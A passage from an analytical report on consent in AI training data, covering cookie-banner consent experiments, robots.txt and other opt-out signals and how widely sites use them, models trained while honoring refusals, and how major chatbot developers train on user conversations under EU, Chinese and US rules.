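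Viljoen argues that one person's data is nearly worthless on its own, while data about many people is very valuable. One person's refusal therefore has little effect on a company and gives that person little bargaining power. She concludes that individual rights cannot represent everyone with an interest in the data, and proposes that democratic institutions govern it instead.

Both works argue from examples and do not measure how accurate such inferences are. For language models, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human annotators had worked out the answers beforehand, so the test covered only attributes that a careful reader could also find. But the models needed far less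 time and money, and they used only the comments they were given to make each guess. They could therefore make the same kind of guess about someone whose writing was never in a training set.

### Experiments on consent banners

Cookie banners provide the best evidence on how people respond to requests for consent, because researchers can vary the design and count the answers. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors, which varied the banner's position, its wording and the choices it offered.

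Utz and colleagues found that visitors were more likely to respond to a consent banner at the lower left of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to choose categories or companies one by one. Highlighting the accept button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if banners asked about each purpose separately and left every box unticked, which they read the GDPR as requiring.

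For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups, made by the five most popular suppliers, from the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions that the researchers drew from European law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. These numbers are rough because the sample was small, but the much larger German study also found that design had strong effects.

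A later experiment found that design can push people towards refusal too. In a study for the French regulator, the CNIL, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) showed six banner designs to 3,947 people in France, and highlighting the refusal option substantially changed their decisions. For a short time afterwards, participants' answers to neutral banners still depended on the design they had seen before.

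American banks can share some customer data with other companies by default. A 1999 federal law lets customers opt out, but only 0.5% had done so, according to a study that Solove cites. In the German cookie study, by contrast, hardly anyone would have agreed to tracking under the strictest design, where it was off by default. The settings differ, and people may care more about one use of their data than the other, but it is still hard to read either figure as a measure of what people want.

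### The case for keeping consent

Some scholars defend consent because it respects autonomy. People may make poor choices about their data, but adults also make poor choices about money and work, and the law usually lets them. Solove himself accepts this, so he does not want to abolish consent. Levinson and Pozen, in *Disconsents*, describe a crisis of consent across American law but still regard consent as indispensable to a liberal legal order that values autonomy.

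In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser argues that lawmakers should keep privacy notices even if they stop treating silence as agreement, because notices are one of the few established tools for transparency. Regulators, journalists and researchers can use disclosures that ordinary customers never open. For example, auditors could trace personal data in open image collections only because the curators had published their sources.

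Others blame bad interfaces for the failures of consent. The banner experiments are good evidence for this view, since they show that many people who would otherwise refuse don't when a company makes refusing harder. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR, describes a study that found manipulative designs (dark patterns) on 297 of 300 news websites. If nearly every banner steers people towards acceptance, we can learn little from the results about how consent would work under fair conditions.

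Regulators can act against consent banners that discourage refusal. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined 150 million euros for a banner that showed the refusal option only after an extra click. The EU's Digital Services Act now restricts dark patterns on online platforms. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that regulators focus on the few suppliers that make most of the pop-ups. In *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024), an invited response to Solove, the law professor Stacy-Ann Elvy also looks for ways to make consent more meaningful.

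Fair design would stop companies from manipulating people into consenting, but it would not make anyone better informed. A visitor who clicks "refuse" on a neutral banner may understand tracking no better than one who clicks "accept". Fair design therefore addresses the objection about manipulation but not the objections about scale, combined data and inference.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue that consent is most valid when people are asked to choose only occasionally, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have good reason to take the decision seriously. A patient deciding on an operation comes close to meeting these conditions, while someone closing a cookie banner falls far short. They argue that the law should give consent less weight the further a request departs from these conditions. They propose relying less on consent and more on rules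 that protect consumers' trust.

### How the arguments apply to training

Most of this literature assumes that a company shows a person a notice and receives some kind of answer. A developer that scrapes the open web does neither. The brother with multiple sclerosis never sees a notice or a consent button, so the evidence on reading, bias and banner design does not apply to him, and neither does the reply that better interfaces would help.

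The arguments apply in full to people with accounts on platforms or chatbots. The consequences of consenting are also harder to weigh when the data will train a model. A shop can explain that it needs an address to deliver a parcel, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will use the model for, or predict which passages it will memorise. Even a short, clear notice can therefore omit what people would most want to know.

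Some people, however, can decide about training without estimating its risks, because they object to a company building a commercial product from their words whatever the consequences. The autonomy argument is strongest for them, and they can answer one question about training more easily than a page of cookie purposes. Consent to training also meets one of Richards and Hartzog's conditions, since a chatbot user might face the choice only once or twice, but it falls short on another because the harm is hard to picture.

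The number of companies to deal with is a much smaller problem for chatbot users than for people who appear on scraped pages. Someone who uses two chatbots has two companies to deal with, far fewer than the 1,462 in McDonald and Cranor's estimate. But the brother would have to write to every developer that had copied the forum, and he could not draw up a list of them. His position is worse than the one Solove described, in which people know most of the companies they deal with.

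Solove's point about combined data applies less to training than to the use of the finished model. A data broker harms people by joining records about the same person. Pre-training mixes billions of texts without building a file on anyone, so it probably does little of this kind of harm, apart from the passages a model memorises. The risk is greater when someone uses the model, especially one connected to web search, to combine what a person has left on different sites. Staab and colleagues' results suggest that this has become cheap. By contrast, Solove's cost-benefit problem arises from the start, because an author has to decide whether to consent to training before anyone knows how people will use the model.

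The argument about people who refuse consent is much stronger when data is used to train models. Suppose the sister keeps her posts out of every training set. The models will still learn from other carers how people with multiple sclerosis live and write. Her refusal has some value, because it would prevent a model from repeating what she wrote about her brother. But it would not stop an insurer from asking a model to guess from the brother's own emails whether he is ill. He would be in Ben's position, because the model's guess would rely on data that other people agreed to share.

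This does not make it wrong to train on the other carers' posts. What a model learns from them could also help the brother understand his treatment, and Viljoen stresses that relations between people create much of the social value of data as well as the harm. The harm to the brother comes from the insurer's use of the model. A rule against such inferences would protect him no matter who supplied the training data, but a stricter consent rule for training would protect him only if almost everyone refused.

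The evidence on defaults is relevant whenever a company can reach the people whose data it wants. If the European users who could object to Meta's training behaved like the bank customers, most will have stayed with the default, so a low number of objections would not show that users approved, nor would a low number of opt-ins under an opt-in system show that they disapproved. The 0.1% estimate may also be a poor guide to how many people would agree to training, because accepting cookies brings website visitors no obvious benefit, while users may see a benefit in improving a chatbot they rely on.

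The dilemma about paternalism is much weaker for scraped data. A law that kept strangers' health details out of training sets would not override the brother's choice, because nobody gave him one. People who want their stories in a training set could still volunteer them. The dilemma remains for users who understand a chatbot's settings and choose to share their conversations. A ban on training with those conversations would override their choice, as the draft Chinese rules for banks and insurers would override the choice of willing customers.

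## Could developers train only on data from people who agreed?

Nobody asked the brother whether a developer could train a model on his sister's post. The developer could ask him first and leave the post out unless he agreed, but scraping makes every condition of valid consent hard to meet.

### Where consent breaks down

A developer would have to reach the brother before asking for his consent, which is why the EDPB thinks consent would most probably not work for scraping. To ask him, the developer would have to work out which man in the small town has the illness, find his address and store it next to his diagnosis. That might intrude on his privacy more than the training would. The EDPB also notes that a controller whose work doesn't require it to identify people need not gather extra information just to comply with the GDPR.

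A page also often concerns several people. If a woman agrees to the use of a post that is mostly about her brother, and he refuses, the developer could cut the sentences about him, but little of the post would remain.

Consent has to cover a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opt-outs for copyrighted work create a related problem, because creators must either accept every future use of a model forever or miss any benefit from it. People asked to consent to training on their personal data would face the same choice.

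If someone agreed and later withdrew consent, the finished training run would stay lawful, as it would in China, and their data would be hard to remove from the model. In practice, the withdrawal would reliably affect only the next model.

### What asking would cost

Suppose a developer scrapes one million pages, a tiny crawl by current standards, and wants consent from every private person on them. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible:

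- Of every thousand pages, 200 mention identifiable living people who are not public figures, two on each page. (Minamoto and colleagues found names in about 400 of every thousand Japanese texts, but some names belong to celebrities, characters or the dead.)
- Finding and writing to one person takes 15 minutes of work at 24 euros an hour, or 6 euros.
- The developer finds half of the people, and one in ten of those agrees. The others refuse or never reply.

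Suppose a developer has 200,000 pages, each with personal data about two people, and spends 2.4 million euros asking all 400,000 people for consent. Only 20,000 people, or 5%, agree. The developer can use a page only if both people on it agree. If they decide independently, this happens on 0.25% of the pages (0.05 × 0.05), which gives the developer 500 pages at 4,800 euros each. If the two people are relatives, however, they may well decide alike. If both people on a page always gave the same answer, the developer would get 10,000 pages at 240 euros each.

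AI agents could make the search far cheaper. At 10 cents a person, the bill would fall to 40,000 euros, but the developer would still gain at most 1% of its crawl, because lowering the cost doesn't make people more likely to answer its letters. The developer would do better to drop all 200,000 pages that mention people and keep the other 800,000, for which it needs nobody's consent. To do so, it would have to identify the pages to drop, which current filters do imperfectly.

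### Refusals that websites publish

In practice, developers have mostly relied on websites to opt out. The oldest tool for this is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages each named crawler should not fetch. To keep a site out of OpenAI's training data, its owner disallows the whole site for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The owner can do the same for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only rules that apply to all crawlers. Such rules cannot block AI developers without also blocking search engines.

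Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file. *Web Crawler Restrictions* cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules, but *Yes, But Not Always* cites evidence that compliance falls as rules get stricter and that some bots pose as others that face fewer restrictions.

In the EU, these refusals get their legal force from copyright law. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved this use by "machine-readable means". The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. Under data protection law, a refusal is only one factor in the legitimate-interest test.

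Newer signals separate training from other uses. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which lets a site add a line to robots.txt that allows search but refuses AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two categories of use, "train-ai" and "search", which a site can allow or disallow. If two statements conflict, the stricter one prevails. If there is no statement, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson leave developers to decide what to do.

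Their draft of 19 August 2026 does not yet have the working group's consensus. According to an IETF meeting summary, the group failed to agree on an earlier version, and its chairs decided to remove contentious terms and agree on a minimal version first. Even if the standard is finished, recipients could ignore the preferences unless a law required them to comply.

A robots.txt file doesn't show whose preferences it contains. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in the file implies only that the server is its source. It could come from the site's owner, the hosting company or someone else. The standard has no field where a person described on the page could record a refusal.

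### How many sites refuse, and who decides

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues published the best-known audit of these refusals, covering the sites behind three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In April 2023, almost no robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, as *terms.txt* (2026) recounts, restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the corpora, and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. Refusals were more common among large sources, with restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text but only 3.4% of a random sample.

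Refusals spread further over the following months. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a large English corpus of educational web pages, which removed 8% of its tokens. The earlier audit used three other corpora, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of the growth.

The largest recent count, Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), checked 3.4 million reachable sites across the national webs of Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are probably too low, because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30% of reachable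 sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

Sites in a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, depending on the country. Among the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% did. A small carers' forum would most likely not have opted out.

Lawenda also traced who had written each refusal by comparing the files with the templates of platforms and hosting companies. Around August 2026, Shoptet, a platform for online shops, added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search and refuses AI training. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of the Czech and Slovak shops have the refusal. This template accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs on the list. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84%.

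Refusals that a platform switches on by default appear on 60% to 95% of its sites, but refusals that owners must switch on themselves appear on at most 2.1%. As with the American bank customers, these rates are weak evidence of what people want, though here some of the defaults restrict the use of data.

Site owners can also have reasons to allow training they don't want. *terms.txt* reports that, according to Cloudflare, small sites must choose between allowing AI training and losing visibility in search. An owner who allows training under that pressure has hardly agreed freely, let alone on behalf of the people whose data is on the site.

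Suppose the carers' forum runs on a platform that refuses training by default. The refusal would protect the brother, but neither he nor his sister had any part in it, and the forum's owner could reverse it without asking them. If the owner explicitly allowed training, a developer would have the owner's permission but not the brother's consent.

Refusals also come too late for pages that are already in an archive. Lee and colleagues found that many sites in CommonPool now block Common Crawl's crawler. Because that crawler obeys robots.txt, they suspect that the owners added the block after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

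### What models lose when developers respect refusals

In the most direct test, Fan and colleagues trained two language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, and the other on a version without the sites that had refused by January 2025. On ten standard tests, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%.

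The restricted model's small lead comes from a single test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. Without that test, the restricted model trails by about 0.3 points. Either way, the difference in general knowledge is negligible. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, which supplied another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%.

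The restricted model did worse in narrower areas. It was worse at answering questions about facts in tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. It also did worse on medical knowledge, because several large medical publishers don't allow crawlers.

The effect was small partly because a refusal applies only to the site that makes it, and other sites can republish the same text. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. After the filter, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles. In the same way, the forum's refusal would not have kept out a copy of the carers' post on another site.

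The Swiss model Apertus applies the same policy at much larger scale. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the first version with the national supercomputing centre. They trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*).

The team collected robots.txt files from up to two million of the largest source sites in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers by then, they removed its pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013. This cut about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. With this method, developers can honor refusals made after a crawl in any model they have not yet trained.

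The report on the model discusses this filter under the heading "Consent", but the team treated a site as usable if they could not obtain its robots.txt file. The filter is therefore an opt-out for site owners. For the people on the pages, the team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders. The carers' post would have entered the training data with the brother's name and diagnosis unless the forum had refused AI crawlers.

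Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the successor, released in October 2026, in *Apertus 1.5*. They kept the policy on refusals, trained both models further and added images and audio. They compared the larger model with others that anyone can download. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
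|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus is close to the others at following instructions but well behind in mathematics and coding, although it has more than twice as many parameters as any of them. The strongest proprietary models are even further ahead.

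Respecting refusals probably explains little of this. Training data for mathematics and code comes largely from specialised collections, and Fan and colleagues found almost no general loss from the filter. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes its training data and still beats Apertus on three of the five tests. Xu and colleagues suspect that the first 70B model learned too slowly because of a badly chosen setting, and halved its planned additional training to free computers for the next project. Apertus's MMLU score also rose from 70.1% to 76.5% between versions under the same policy. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical Apertus without the filter, so the filter's exact effect at this size is unknown.

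A stricter rule would remove far more data. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of filtering MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding sites that were known to refuse removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites for which the team already had a robots.txt record would have removed about 96%. The sites in the remaining 4% had not agreed to anything, so an opt-in rule for site owners would probably leave less, at least until many more owners answered.

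### Openly licensed text

Developers could also train only on works whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow anyone to use, change and share them for any purpose. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including scientific articles, old books, government documents, computer code and openly licensed web pages. To find the web pages, they used software to search 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a licence on a page may cover only one picture.

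They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on this text, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Both perform about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with a similar computing budget. So a developer can build a working language model from permitted text alone, but only at the level of 2023 models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the later Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.4% on MMLU and Qwen3.5 9B scores 83.7%. Much of that improvement comes from more data and better training methods, so the comparison does not show how much performance a developer loses by using only licensed text.

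An open licence settles the copyright question, but not whether the people described in the text agreed to its use. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that even people who chose such a licence may not have had AI training in mind. Their dataset, the Common Pile, contains forum discussions, chat logs going back to 2004, transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos and centuries of American court decisions. A judge's opinion may be free of copyright and still describe the injuries of a claimant who did not license it and could not have stopped its publication by refusing consent.

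Kandpal and colleagues were very careful about the reverse problem in copyright, which they call licence laundering, where someone republishes a work under a licence they had no right to grant. They left out whole sources when they doubted that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. Their project has no comparable check for personal data. If the sister released her post under an open licence, it would pass the licence check because she wrote it. Her brother holds no copyright in the fact that he is ill, so he has nothing to license or withhold.

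Even if the brother agreed to the use of his diagnosis, a developer could still need his sister's permission to copy her words. Under the GDPR, a developer with a fully licensed corpus still needs a lawful basis for processing the personal data of every living person in it. For most of them, that basis would again be legitimate interest.

Developers could conceivably build a corpus that rests on consent in the data protection sense if they gave up the open web. They could combine material that mentions no living people, such as much old literature, mathematics and code, with contributions from volunteers who write about themselves. Volunteers would know who the developer was, and the developer could ask them directly for consent and leave their texts out of the next model if they changed their minds. The developer would still have to check each contribution for information about other people,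 because volunteers who write about themselves may also mention their relatives.

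## Do chatbot users control whether their conversations are used for training?

Consent should be easiest to get from chatbot users, because the developer can ask them on screen, record the answer and act on it. Yet most large developers train on conversations unless the user objects, and some conversations can end up in the training data even after an objection.

### How a conversation becomes training data

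OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Conversations show a developer what people ask for, how the model answers and how people react. For example, the reply "no, he takes it twice a week" shows that the previous answer was wrong and gives the right one.

Developers use ratings to train chatbots to give answers people prefer. In a common method, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. To learn from a thumbs-down, the second model also needs the answer and the request that led to it, and in a long conversation that request includes everything the user wrote earlier.

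Suppose the sister asks a chatbot about her brother's multiple sclerosis drug and mentions his name, age and symptoms. Eight messages later she asks for a letter to his employer, finds it too stiff and presses thumbs-down. She is rating the letter's tone, but the rating also adds his diagnosis to the feedback data. OpenAI tells users that it may train on the entire conversation after a rating, even if they have opted out. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first detaches the conversation from the user's account, but this does not remove the brother's name from the text.

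### What six developers told their users in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these companies because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, the companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the American market.

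In May 2025, the team started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect anything else the company showed new users. They collected 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. Team members coded the documents by hand, mostly with categories from California's privacy law, and checked each other's work. The documents show what companies tell their users, which may differ from what the companies do. Amazon disclosed so little that the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its Nova chatbot that mentions improving AI models.

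King and colleagues found that all six companies they studied appeared to train on conversations by default, including Anthropic, which announced its switch to this default shortly before the study came out. Microsoft and OpenAI offered a way to opt out, but Meta offered no clear one. King and colleagues write that Google had no clear way to opt out either, but their summary table lists one.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some conversations indefinitely. Google deleted conversations after 18 months by default, though users could choose three or 36 months. Even then, if human reviewers had seen a conversation, Google stored it separately from the user's account and kept it for three years. Google and OpenAI advised users not to enter personal information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information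 that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person.

Only Microsoft described removing names, contact details and sensitive data from conversations before training. Even thorough removal would leave a good deal of personal information, because people explain their circumstances to chatbots at length. For example, King and colleagues write that a conversation may reveal how a person caught HIV as well as that they have it.

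Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's conversations. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI described no separate treatment for teenagers, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Microsoft left under-18s out of its training data, and Anthropic did not accept them as users, though it did not check ages at sign-up. OpenAI now lets parents who have linked a teenager's account control whether it may train on the teenager's conversations.

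Some companies also trained on data from their other products. Microsoft listed its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with adverts as sources. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. A user who wants to keep personal data out of such a company's models may therefore have to consider its other products as well as the chatbot.

Conversations can also enter training data when users share them. Search engines could index shared ChatGPT conversations until OpenAI removed the feature after public complaints. King and colleagues found that Amazon also exposed shared Nova chats to search engines, without the user's name. Any developer can scrape a conversation on an open page, and the user's training setting does not bind other companies.

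### The settings in 2026

Anthropic used to be the exception among these companies. Until 2025, it trained on consumers' conversations only if they opted in or rated an answer, or if its safety systems flagged the conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) changed this for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when subscribers use the coding tool Claude Code. Existing users saw a pop-up with a training setting and had until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude.

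The new rule covered only new or resumed chats. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it in later training.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. The monitoring project Open Terms Archive recorded it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training goes ahead unless the user disables the setting (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Both descriptions are fair. A screen that every user must pass informs people better than a line in a privacy policy. But a user in a hurry who accepts the terms without changing the setting has only failed to opt out, and the experiments on cookie banners suggest that many people will do the same.

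ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. King and colleagues object to the label because it makes refusing seem selfish. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have the setting too, but it applies only in the browser where they change it. Opting out covers new conversations, not earlier ones that OpenAI has already used.

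The main switch does not cover several kinds of data. Voice conversations have a separate control, as does the additional material that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can collect from a user's programming environment. OpenAI may also train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity, regardless of the user's setting. It says this is to prevent cyber misuse.

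Anthropic makes a similar exception for conversations that its systems flag for safety review, which it may use to train models that detect misuse. There is a good argument for this, since a company would struggle to learn to recognise abuse if abusers could withhold the examples. But people whose conversations are flagged by mistake also lose the ability to withhold them.

Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude are not used for training. These modes help people who know beforehand that a conversation will be private, but someone who starts by asking for a recipe and ends by describing an illness has to delete the chat afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. During the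 *New York Times*'s copyright case in 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not change its training settings.

According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China also train on user data by default and let users opt out.

The table gives the rules for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and King and colleagues' findings for the other four American companies in May 2025.

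| Chatbot | Training on chats by default | How long the developer keeps chats | Opt-out and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, on personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Opt-out for new chats; does not cover rated chats or Trusted Access sessions; separate settings for voice and Codex environments |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user disables the setting | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off; up to five years for rated chats | Opt-out; does not cover rated or safety-flagged chats |
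| Gemini (Google) | Yes | 18 months, adjustable to three or 36; three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Unclear in 2025; under-18s had to opt in |
| Meta AI | Yes | No fixed limit | No clear opt-out in 2025 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | For a limited time | Opt-out; no training on uploaded files or on under-18s' chats |
| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently, from a notice in the chatbot | Some chats indefinitely | No opt-out in the policies |
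| Chinese consumer products | Nearly all | Depends on the provider; the law forbids unlawful retention of identifiable records | Opt-out; companion services need separate consent for sensitive information |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states on these pages how many users have switched training off. American bank customers almost never opted out of data sharing, which suggests that few chatbot users may have done so either, though a switch in an app is easier to find than a form from a bank.

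### European rules for conversations

Developers in Europe could ask for consent to train on conversations, but companies prefer to rely on legitimate interest, as they do for scraped data. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI relies on its contract with the user to answer prompts and on legitimate interest to train on them, and it acknowledges the user's right to object. King and colleagues found that every developer in their sample that mentioned the GDPR also relied on legitimate interest for training.

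The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping do not cover users' conversations, so only the general test in its 2024 opinion applies to them, without the detailed examples available to scrapers. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce briefly considered these conversations in May 2024. It concluded that OpenAI must clearly tell users that it may train on what they type, and must be able to prove that it told them. It also concluded that telling users counts in the balancing test.

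The balance is different for conversations than for public posts. Chatbot users know who the developer is and can refuse before training starts, which helps the developer. But they type in private, often about things they would tell few people. One of the Cologne court's main reasons for siding with Meta was that the posts were already public, and that reason does not apply to conversations.

A developer may also find necessity harder to show, because it could ask users for consent. Anthropic built leading models for years without training on consumers' chats by default, which suggests that asking first can work adequately. Asking may still be less effective, since volunteers would supply fewer conversations and perhaps less typical ones. As with scraping, the outcome may depend on which of the two standards of necessity a court applies.

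Sensitive data is a more serious obstacle. A user who tells a chatbot about her depression has not made it public, so the exception that the Cologne court applied to public profiles does not apply. The most obvious remaining exception is explicit consent, which a setting that is on by default cannot provide. The EDPB has accepted the analogy with search engines only for scraping. The Council's proposed article on AI would help developers considerably, provided that the illnesses people mention to chatbots count as incidental.

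The exception for ratings also looks weak if a company treats the click as permission. Someone who has opted out and then presses thumbs-down most likely wants to complain about an answer, and may not realise that this lets the company use the whole conversation for training.

### Chinese rules for conversations

Chinese law appears to require more. Private chats are not public information, and a provider can hardly rely on its contract with the user, because training a future model is not obviously necessary to answer the user's question, which leaves consent as the legal basis. Article 11 of the 2023 measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China also bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that identify a user, and requires them to deal promptly with requests to see, correct or delete personal information.

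Official Chinese guidance has allowed an opt-out. TC260-003, the guideline that preceded the national standard GB/T 45654, tells providers that train on users' inputs to offer a convenient way to opt out, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. GB/T 45654 requires a record of the user's authorisation, but providers can probably treat acceptance of the service terms as authorisation. That is hard to reconcile with the PIPL's requirement that consent be voluntary, explicit and fully informed.

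Chinese regulators came close to requiring opt-in consent for one kind of service. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people, such as virtual companions. Article 15 of the draft barred providers from training on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without separate consent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called this rule the most burdensome of the draft's operating requirements and a major change from existing rules.

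Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 16 is narrower than the draft and requires separate consent only for training on interaction data that is sensitive personal information. A companion app may therefore train on a user's complaints about her boss under the general rules, but has to ask before it trains on what she wrote about her depression. The provider has to tell the two apart, which specialised classifiers did badly on Japanese web text. A cautious provider would ask about all conversations, as the draft would have required.

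The measures also cover few chatbots. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, they exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars) for refusing to correct a violation. That is a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also order the provider to stop the service.

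Children get more protection. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and they need a parent's consent before processing the personal information of a child under 14. Caixin Global reports that people aged 19 or younger made up 26.4% of China's generative AI users at the end of 2025.

### United States rules and the warning about changed terms

In the United States, a developer can generally train on its adult users' conversations without asking, as long as it keeps its promises and its users could reasonably expect the training. California law gives users more power over their chats than over scraped pages, because they can have the chats deleted, but it gives them little power to stop training in advance. OpenAI, for example, states in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that it does not use sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, so their right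 to limit its use does not apply.

The main federal limit applies when a company changes its policy. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They pointed to older cases, including a 2004 complaint that Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had changed its privacy policy without telling customers so that it could share their data with others.

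The FTC's warning interprets existing law rather than creating a new rule, and it lets companies adopt worse terms if they do so openly. Anthropic's 2025 change would probably be acceptable under the warning, because the company notified users directly and did not train on their old conversations unless they resumed them. The FTC's concern applies more to changes on the many secondary pages where developers explain training. King and colleagues found that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy, but not about changes to these secondary pages. OpenAI describes its exceptions for Trusted Access and Codex on one such help page.

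### People who have no setting to change

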